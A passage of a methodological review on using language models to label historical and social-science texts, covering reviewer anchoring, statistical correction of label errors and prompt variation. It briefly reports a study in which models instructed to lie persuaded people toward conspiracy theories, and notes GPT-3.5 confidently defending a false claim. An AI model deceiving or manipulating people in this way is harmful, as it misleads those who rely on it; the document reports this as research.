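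The links can also determine a label. Schelb and colleagues trained a simple classifier on numbers derived from the links and the lengths of the passages. It had an F1 of 0.70 at separating true sources from other candidates, compared with 0.51 for the similarity score used earlier. The links are among the reasons for this classifier's label, because it receives almost nothing else. When a language model writes a paragraph beside its label, there is no guarantee that the paragraph contains the reasons for the label.

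But marks can express only what the annotation scheme allows. Jerome takes Virgil's *laudes Herculeas*, the praises of Hercules, and writes *laudes femineas*, the praises of women. The scheme records this as a substitution between unrelated words. A reader may think the replacement is the whole point of the borrowing, but needs a sentence to explain why. Links between two passages also cannot show that both go back to a third, as when 1 Peter quotes Isaiah and happens to resemble Matthew. It therefore makes sense to ask a model for marks as evidence and a short text explaining the rule, the context and any rival source. Then the editor can see which words each statement is about.

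### What happens when people review a model's labels

The case for checkable justifications assumes that experts do check them. In experiments, people often accepted what the model suggested.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccination, for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Some workers saw labels suggested by a model, without justifications. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The majority chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when workers saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they did, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident than those who did not, but no faster, though an extra question about the suggestions may have slowed them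 down.

Testing a model against labels from people who saw its suggestions can seriously inflate its score. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people based their decision about vaccination on data, while workers with suggestions found 19. The suggestions also made the annotators agree more with one another, so high agreement among reviewers who have all seen the same suggestions is poor evidence of reliability.

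Some of the new labels may have been right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a project on classifying speakers by attributes such as sex or diet, reports that annotators working without suggestions often found only about half the true cases in a subset chosen for its disagreements, though the labels they did give were nearly always right. For example, the model took the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the annotators had overlooked. The project's annotators now record their own labels before seeing the model's, so they can catch omissions and the project still has a record of their independent judgment.

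A model's suggestions can sway experts too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy specialists to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. GPT-4's labels had a precision of 44 percent and a recall of 58 percent when measured against specialists who had worked unaided, compared with 71 and 80 percent against specialists who had seen its suggestions. F1 rose from about 0.50 to 0.75, not much less than the rise among the online workers. With only four specialists and four interviews, the size of the effect is uncertain. Unlike the online workers, the specialists were faster with the suggestions, reading 225 words a minute instead of 96.

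GPT-4's suggestions also affected what the specialists noticed. In an earlier stage, the two who used them drew up a list of 12 topics, while the two who worked without them listed 27. All four then agreed on a list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. An editor who only checks what a model writes may likewise never think of a rule or parallel that it left out.

Justifications give the reviewer something to check, and they help when the model is right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers judged whether difficult factual claims were true. Different groups saw the claim alone, passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, explanations for both sides, or passages with an explanation. The table gives the workers' accuracy.

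| What the workers saw | When GPT-3.5's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| One explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Passages and one explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Workers who read a wrong explanation were right less often than those who had no help. Overall, workers who read one explanation were right 74 percent of the time, while the explanations were right 78 percent of the time, so human review did not improve on the model. Workers who spotted a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, so a consistent error would have been harder to catch.

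These figures also give a rough idea of when one explanation is more useful than source passages. If the model is right with probability q, the two are equally useful when

0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.70. Above that, explanations lead to more correct answers, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. This assumes that people would trust a better or worse model to the same degree. A reviewer's main job is to catch the model's errors, though, and for that the passages were better at any q. Arguments for both sides worked about as well as passages on the errors but less well elsewhere, partly because GPT-3.5 could invent facts for the wrong side. For a false claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, it wrote a confident defence, although he ranked fifth.

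In an experiment published in 2024, the research group Megagon Labs separated the effect of a model's label from that of its explanation. When the model was wrong, seeing its label made annotators less accurate, and adding the explanation neither reduced this effect nor made it worse. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels. It suggests that people skip checking written explanations because it takes too much effort, and recommends interfaces that make users think before they accept an answer.

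A convincing argument can also be false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some models argued for the theory and others against it, and their instructions allowed them to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and the arguments against the theory were not consistently more persuasive. They did produce more of the large changes, however, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments.

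None of these reviewers was an editor working with the manuscripts. A specialist in Arabic can check a root far more easily than an online worker can check a baseball record, and she may be harder to mislead. But she may have 5,000 pairs to review, and each check takes time. It is safest for her to label the held-out set before seeing any of the model's labels or justifications. For the remaining pairs, she can record a quick label first, read the model's justification only where its label differs from hers, and check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

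The Latin word links would benefit from the same precaution. Anchoring is unlikely to have affected the copies, since identical words are easy to spot, but it could have affected the substitutions, where the annotator had to decide whether one word stands in for another. A Latinist who marked 100 pairs without seeing any suggestions could show how much the suggestions changed the results.

### Whether a model needs a method of interpretation

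Dörpinghaus and Tiemann (2025), in *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, argue on conceptual and experimental grounds that checking individual statements misses the point, because interpretation requires a method and language models lack one. Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, takes account of the author's situation and the reader's and, in some of the theological traditions they survey, of the influence of the Holy Spirit. They hold that a language model cannot supply these and can at most automate formal steps, such as dividing a text into units and identifying its characters.

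Dörpinghaus and Tiemann therefore tested those steps. They reasoned that a model with a coherent method would give similar answers each time, and that different models using the same method would agree. They had four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3, divide each text into sections and count the people in it, ten times per model. The texts were Schiller's "Ode to Joy", a chapter of Acts, an essay by Kant and the greeting "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen".

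The answers varied widely. Qwen 2.5 divided Schiller's poem into between 7 and 83 sections. ChatGPT-4 was more consistent, dividing it into 24 to 27, but its count of the people in the poem ranged from 0 to 28. ChatGPT-4 found 21 or 22 sections in the German text of Acts and between 7 and 10 in the English. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann conclude that models rely on surface patterns and are unsuited to real interpretation.

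The experiment shows only that these models did not settle on one definition and keep to it, which is a good reason to put definitions in the codebook. Some of the variation may come from an undefined category, since "section" could mean a stanza, a sentence or a change of topic. No human readers did the same task, and they might also have disagreed about how many people appear in an ode that addresses all humanity. Counting sections is also very different from explaining what a passage means.

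A scholar can also reply that a statement does not need a method behind it if others can check it. Cowen-Breen and colleagues report that their program helped find errors that philologists working on the same texts had missed. The program used only word probabilities, with no theory of Byzantine prose. Philologists supplied the method when they consulted the manuscript and decided what the text should be.

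This reply works when scholars agree on a method of checking that doesn't depend on the model. It is weaker for labels like those given to the courtier's speech in the *Book of Han*. Anyone can confirm that he borrowed his words from the *Analects*, but the two experts disagreed about why he used them, and a model could justify either label with true statements.

Inconsistent reasons may be acceptable for a single passage, since a historian can weigh the justification as she would a colleague's suggestion. Across thousands of passages, a model that applies different standards to different speeches could produce labels that are each defensible but mean different things. An editor can check for this by running the model several times on the same passages and comparing the reasons as well as the labels. If the label stays the same while the reasons keep changing, the codebook probably needs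 to state which reasons count.

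## From labels to historical conclusions

Historians who label thousands of texts usually want to compare groups of them, such as two genres or two centuries. If the model makes more mistakes in one group than in the other, the comparison can be wrong even when most of the labels are right.

Suppose a historian wants to know whether pamphlets discussed debt more often in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth. She has 5,000 pamphlets from each century, and in fact 20 percent of each group discuss it. A language model wrongly flags 5 percent of the pamphlets that do not discuss debt. Of those that do, it finds 90 percent in the later century but only 60 percent in the earlier one, because of the older spelling.

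| | Earlier century | Later century |
|---|---|---|
| Pamphlets that discuss debt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 600 | 900 |
| Other pamphlets wrongly flagged | 200 | 200 |
| All flagged pamphlets | 800 (16%) | 1,100 (22%) |

The model's labels show a rise from 16 to 22 percent that never happened. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the rise runs from 4.5 to 7.5 points, so the historian would call it highly significant. With 50,000 pamphlets per century, the interval would narrow to between 5.5 and 6.5 points, and she would be even more confident in a false result. The interval accounts for chance in which pamphlets were selected, but not for mistakes in the labels. She could not detect the false rise from the model's overall accuracy, which is 91 percent.

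If p is the true share, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

flagged share = rp + f(1 − p)

When recall (r) and the false alarm rate (f) are the same in both centuries, the apparent change is (r − f) times the true one. Equal error rates therefore cannot produce a rise where there was none, but they can make a real one too small to detect. With a recall of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 5.5 points. Fang and colleagues similarly distinguish random errors, which usually weaken a relationship, from systematic errors, which can distort it in any direction.

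### Correcting the two counts

To correct the counts, the historian can draw 100 pamphlets at random from each century and label them herself, without looking at the model's labels. Suppose she finds four false alarms and two misses in the later sample, and four false alarms and eight misses in the earlier one. She subtracts the false alarms and adds the misses:

later century: 22% − 4% + 2% = 20%

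earlier century: 16% − 4% + 8% = 20%

The correction removes the false rise, but the corrected figures are uncertain because a real sample would seldom contain exactly the average number of errors, as these samples do. The 95 percent interval for the change is 0 plus or minus 8.3 points. She can no longer claim a rise, though a real one of several points remains possible. To narrow the interval to plus or minus 3 points, she would need about 760 checked pamphlets per century.

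The model's labels still save her some work. With only her own 200 labels, the interval would be plus or minus 11.1 points, and she would need to label about 180 pamphlets per century to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

She has to correct each century separately. If she pooled the samples, she would find eight false alarms and ten misses in 200 pamphlets and add one percentage point to each century's figure. The corrected figures would be 17 and 23 percent, and the false rise would remain. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who plan to compare periods make sure the expert-labelled set covers each period.

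Checking only the flagged pamphlets would not help, even if the historian read all 1,900. Removing every false alarm would leave 12 percent in the earlier century and 18 percent in the later one, because the missed pamphlets are among those she never opened. A historian can therefore confirm every case by hand and still report a change that did not occur.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give a general version of this correction, which they call design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

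Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

The expert's label for text i is Yᵢ, either 1 or 0, and ĝᵢ is a prediction of it. The prediction can be based on the language model's label and anything else known about the text, such as its date. Rᵢ is 1 if the expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that the sampling procedure selects the text for expert labelling.

In the simplest case, ĝ is just the model's label. The historian checked 100 of 5,000 pamphlets per century, so π is 0.02 and each checked pamphlet stands for 50. Unchecked pamphlets and those the model labelled correctly keep the model's label. A missed pamphlet gets the value 0 + 50 × (1 − 0) = 50, and a false alarm gets 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. For the later century, the total is

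1,100 + (2 × 50) − (4 × 50) = 1,000

or 20 percent of 5,000. The earlier century gives 800 + (8 × 50) − (4 × 50), which is also 1,000. Values like 50 and −49 mean nothing for a single pamphlet, and the method does not reveal which of the unchecked labels are wrong. It corrects only averages and the results of regressions, which estimate how the share varies with date, author, genre and so on.

The correction works because R / π averages 1 over all the samples that the historian might have drawn. The prediction ĝ therefore cancels out on average, leaving the expert's label Y, however biased the model is. This requires that π is known and above zero for every text. The probabilities may differ between texts, so the historian can check a larger share of the flagged pamphlets than of the others if she records both rates. If she chooses pamphlets because they look interesting, π is unknown and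 the correction fails.

Egami and colleagues usually estimate ĝ with a separate statistical model. They divide the texts into five parts and predict each part using expert labels from the other four, so a text's own expert label never affects its prediction.

They tested the method on 18 datasets from social science. In one about misinformation, a language model's labels were 78 percent accurate, but the share of misinformation calculated from them was off by 9 points. Over repeated samples, the uncorrected 95 percent interval contained the true share less than 1 percent of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected interval contained it 96 percent of the time. The corrected estimate's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a task about toxicity, where the model's labels were only 57 percent accurate, the correction reduced the typical error from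 5.0 to 4.9.

The rarer a category is, the more accurate the model's labels must be to improve the estimate. If a share p of texts belongs to the category, expert labels alone have a variance of p(1 − p) per text. When ĝ is the model's label, the variance of the correction is roughly the share of labels that are wrong. The model's labels therefore help only if that share is below p(1 − p), which is about 16 percent for a theme in 20 percent of texts and about 1 percent for a theme in 1 percent of texts. Estimating ĝ separately can give bad labels less weight, but the right weight is hard to estimate from few expert labels.

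Adding a language model's labels to expert labels can make the estimate less precise. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared the two parties' incivility in about 2,900 tweets by American legislators. When experts had labelled 290 of the tweets, their labels alone gave an interval 25 points wide. Adding labels from a single language model, with the correction, widened it to between 30 and 46 points. A weighted combination of three open models brought it back to about 25 points, no narrower than with expert labels alone.

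The correction also assumes that the expert's labels are right. If she overlooks half the discussions of debt, the corrected count will be half what it should be. If she overlooks a larger share of them in texts with the older spelling, the corrected counts will again show the false rise.

### Changes between runs, versions and prompts

Two historians who label the same texts with the same codebook may get different totals if they use different models or prompts, or run the same model at different times.

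Repeated runs of one model often produce similar scores. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's tests, three runs of Gemma 4 gave F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. But individual labels can change between runs even when the scores are similar, and a few changes can matter in a small corpus.

Version changes are harder to notice. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that OpenAI offers some models under names ending in "latest", which start to refer to a newer version without notice. They also report that when Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months, the results changed enough to affect later statistical analysis, although a Llama model on the researchers' own computer varied less than human coders did. If the historian labels the seventeenth century in March and the eighteenth in June, an unannounced update in between could look like a historical change. She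 can avoid this by sending the pamphlets to the model in random order, so that an update affects both centuries.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings meant to be equivalent, while substituting synonyms moved them by only 3. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled 37.1 percent of texts as opposing abortion with one reasonable prompt and 53.9 percent with another. The true share was 67.5 percent, so averaging the two estimates would still have given a figure far too low.

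Differences in labels between prompts can show which texts are difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 64 versions of a prompt and found that labels generally varied more on texts that human annotators disagreed about. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that taking a majority vote across prompts removes only some of the variation.

According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), choosing a model means choosing a particular pattern of errors. In the study of tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tried ten combinations of prompt and language model, with GPT-5.5 among the models. All ten sets of labels made Republicans look more uncivil than Democrats, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them, whereas the expert labels made Democrats look more uncivil. A historian who tested all ten combinations as a check would have become more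 confident in the wrong answer. The correction brought every estimate close to the expert result.

### How often a conclusion changes

The largest study of this problem is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's.

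A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The model's labels could show a significant difference where the human labels did not (a false finding), miss a significant difference, or reverse its direction. The overall risk is half the sum of these three error rates, so cases with and without a real difference count equally.

| Source of labels | False findings | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
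|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

GPT-4o's labels led to about three times as many false findings as random labels did. Random errors affect both groups equally and mostly hide differences, but a model's errors can depend on the same features that distinguish the groups, as with the old spelling. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was still off by about 40 percent on average.

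On one task, even highly accurate labels, with an F1 of 0.93, led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion did not depend on how well the human annotators agreed with one another, so a comparison can be wrong even when the category is clear.

These percentages probably overstate how often a model would mislead a careful historian. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so if the human labels give 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the model's conclusion counts as wrong, though the evidence has hardly changed. When the human result was close to the threshold, the risk of a false finding approached 70 percent. Baumann and colleagues also did not measure how often labels from a second group of human annotators would have led to a different conclusion. But many errors occurred far from the threshold, and the reversed differences are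 hard to dismiss. The models in their study are now out of date, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found the same kind of reversal with models from 2026.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. When Baumann and colleagues counted only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 percent. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result can produce a false positive without meaning to.

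Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style, such as whether the prompt was detailed or included examples, accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in risk that their statistical model explained. This is compatible with the large effects of wording in other studies, because rewording a prompt can overturn an individual result even if no prompt style is safer on average.

They also tested remedies. With 100 human labels and no model, false findings fell to about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 38 percent when researchers used the model's labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false findings substantially, but it missed more real differences. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20 percent, lower than any method that used a language model.

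This looks less favourable to the correction than Egami and colleagues' results, but even they often found only small gains over expert labels alone. A historian who can label 1,000 texts herself should therefore first check whether those labels are enough to answer her question. The model is most useful when it is accurate and the corpus is much larger than she could read.

### What to decide in advance and what to record

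Many of these choices are harmless if the historian makes them before she sees the result. She can write down the planned comparison, the smallest difference that would matter, and the level of agreement with experts that this comparison requires. Baumann and colleagues recommend publishing this plan in advance, including the models, prompts and settings, and then reporting the results for all of them.

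She also has to develop the prompt without spoiling the test. Fang and colleagues suggest dividing the expert-labelled texts into three parts:

| Stage | Share of labelled texts | What the researcher may do |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 10–20% | Read the errors and revise the prompt freely |
| Select | 40–60% | Compare a fixed list of prompts and choose one |
| Evaluate | 20–30% | Test the chosen prompt, with no further changes |

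With 400 labelled pamphlets, she might use 60 to explore, 220 to select a prompt and 120 to evaluate it. Only the last 120 should go into the correction, because she has fitted the prompt to the others. But that leaves 60 pamphlets per century, which would make the estimated change uncertain by almost 11 points in either direction. A historian who mainly wants a corrected count should therefore compare fewer prompts and keep more labels for evaluation.

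The historian can use a balanced test set, which Fang and colleagues prefer, for the correction only if she knows each text's probability of selection. For example, she could check one in 11 of the pamphlets flagged in the later century and one in 39 of the rest, which gives 100 of each, and use those rates as π.

Fang and colleagues recommend keeping the full text of every prompt, including discarded versions, along with the exact model name and version, the settings, the time of each request and all of the model's output. Their accompanying code saves most of this automatically. Before publishing these records, a researcher has to remove confidential or copyrighted text, which may include unpublished transcriptions.

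None of this ensures that another scholar will get identical labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if its results fall within limits set beforehand, such as two standard deviations of the original average. The original researcher must therefore run the model several times and report the spread. Karjus adds that nobody expects a human study to be repeated with the same research assistants, so it is more reasonable to ask for a documented procedure whose results others can check.

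The expert labels are the most durable part of the record. If a provider withdraws the model, a later scholar can label the pamphlets with another model, compare its labels with the same expert labels and recalculate the correction.

### Where experts should look

An expert can learn more about her codebook from some texts than from others. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models to find those more useful texts. They worked with two education specialists who had spent six months developing a codebook for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. It had 29 categories, plus a label for remarks that fitted none of them.

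Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the earliest version of the codebook to 6,595 remarks by tutors. He and colleagues measured the disagreement on each remark as

D = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) / log₂ n

where p(c) is the share of the n models that chose category c. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different category. With six models, it is about 0.25 for a split of five to one and 0.39 for three to three.

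The experts then helped a language model revise the early codebook in three ways. They edited its proposed revisions, answered questions it generated about unclear rules, or, without seeing the models' labels, labelled disputed remarks and explained their reasons. The six models then applied each revised codebook to 4,032 other remarks, for which the experts had already agreed on labels.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert for the revision |
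|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Experts edited the revisions (better version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | six months of the project |

The language model could find the disputed boundaries, but an expert had to decide where they should lie. Asking experts to approve the model's wording had almost no effect, while 120 labels with reasons raised accuracy by 11.5 points. The first result fits the evidence that reviewers tend to accept what a model suggests.

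The three hours cannot be fairly compared with the six months, however, because the experts had already finished their own codebook and could use everything they had learned from it. They also did the three tasks in the same order, with the most successful one last. The test may also have put their final codebook at a disadvantage, since they never updated the labels they had agreed on under earlier rules. The study gives good reason to try the method, but with only one project and two experts, it does not establish how much time the method saves. Even with the best codebook, more than a third of the labels were wrong.

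Disagreement between models also cannot reveal the errors that they all share. In the study of tweets, five combinations of language model and prompt all gave the same wrong label to 298 tweets, about 10 percent of the total. On average, two of these combinations shared 52 percent of the errors that either one made, compared with about 13 percent if their errors had been independent. RoBERTa, which Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained on expert labels, labelled 182 of the 298 correctly, but a majority vote would still have given the wrong label every time. Agreement between models justifies more confidence in a label, as it did for borrowings from the *Analects*, but it cannot replace an expert's check.

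An expert therefore needs to check both texts on which the models disagree and texts on which they agree. She can use the disputed texts to improve the codebook and a separate random sample to correct the count, or she can combine the two aims in one sample. Suppose the models disagree on 1,000 of 5,000 pamphlets, and she checks 100 of those and 100 of the other 4,000, both chosen at random. Each error she finds then counts as 10 in the correction if the pamphlet was disputed and as 40 if it was not. Half of her checks go to the disputed fifth of the corpus, and the other half can reveal mistakes that the models share.

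### Studies without expert checks

Many projects never compare the model's labels with an expert's. In October 2026, Karjus argued that such a study is "not inherently invalid", though its labels and conclusions are less well established, much as they are when a single expert labels everything and nobody checks the work. He thinks the amount of checking should depend on how much the researcher claims. If resources are short, comparing several models and prompts, with occasional human checks, can provide some evidence.

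Others are stricter. Fang and colleagues consider an expert-labelled subset essential. Baumann and colleagues want researchers to treat every statistical conclusion drawn from a language model's labels as preliminary until they confirm it another way. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would apply the correction to every task.

Karjus is right that a missing check does not make a conclusion false. Some differences are large enough to hold even if the model makes many errors. If the model had flagged 10 percent of the earlier pamphlets and 60 percent of the later ones, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a recall between 60 and 90 percent, the true share would have risen from between 6 and 9 percent to at least 65 percent. But the historian would need some evidence for those error rates, and she has little without expert labels from both centuries.

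A model is only partly comparable to a lone expert. Like the model, the expert may overlook more in one century than in the other. But she usually helped to define the category and can explain her decisions. She also rarely labels enough texts to produce a very narrow confidence interval around a wrong number, while a model can label that many in an afternoon.

For comparisons between periods, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Karjus himself suggests checking a model's performance separately in each group. At one minute per pamphlet, the 200 checks in the example would take three hours and twenty minutes. A historian who claims that interest in debt grew by six points has little excuse for skipping them, but one who only wants to find pamphlets worth reading can reasonably do so, since she will judge each pamphlet herself.

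A check is harder when experts disagree about the category itself, as they do about imitations of Homer in the gospels. The historian can then calculate the correction separately with each expert's labels. If the rise appears under both a strict and a generous definition, she can report it without settling the dispute. If it appears under only one, she should say that her conclusion depends on that definition.
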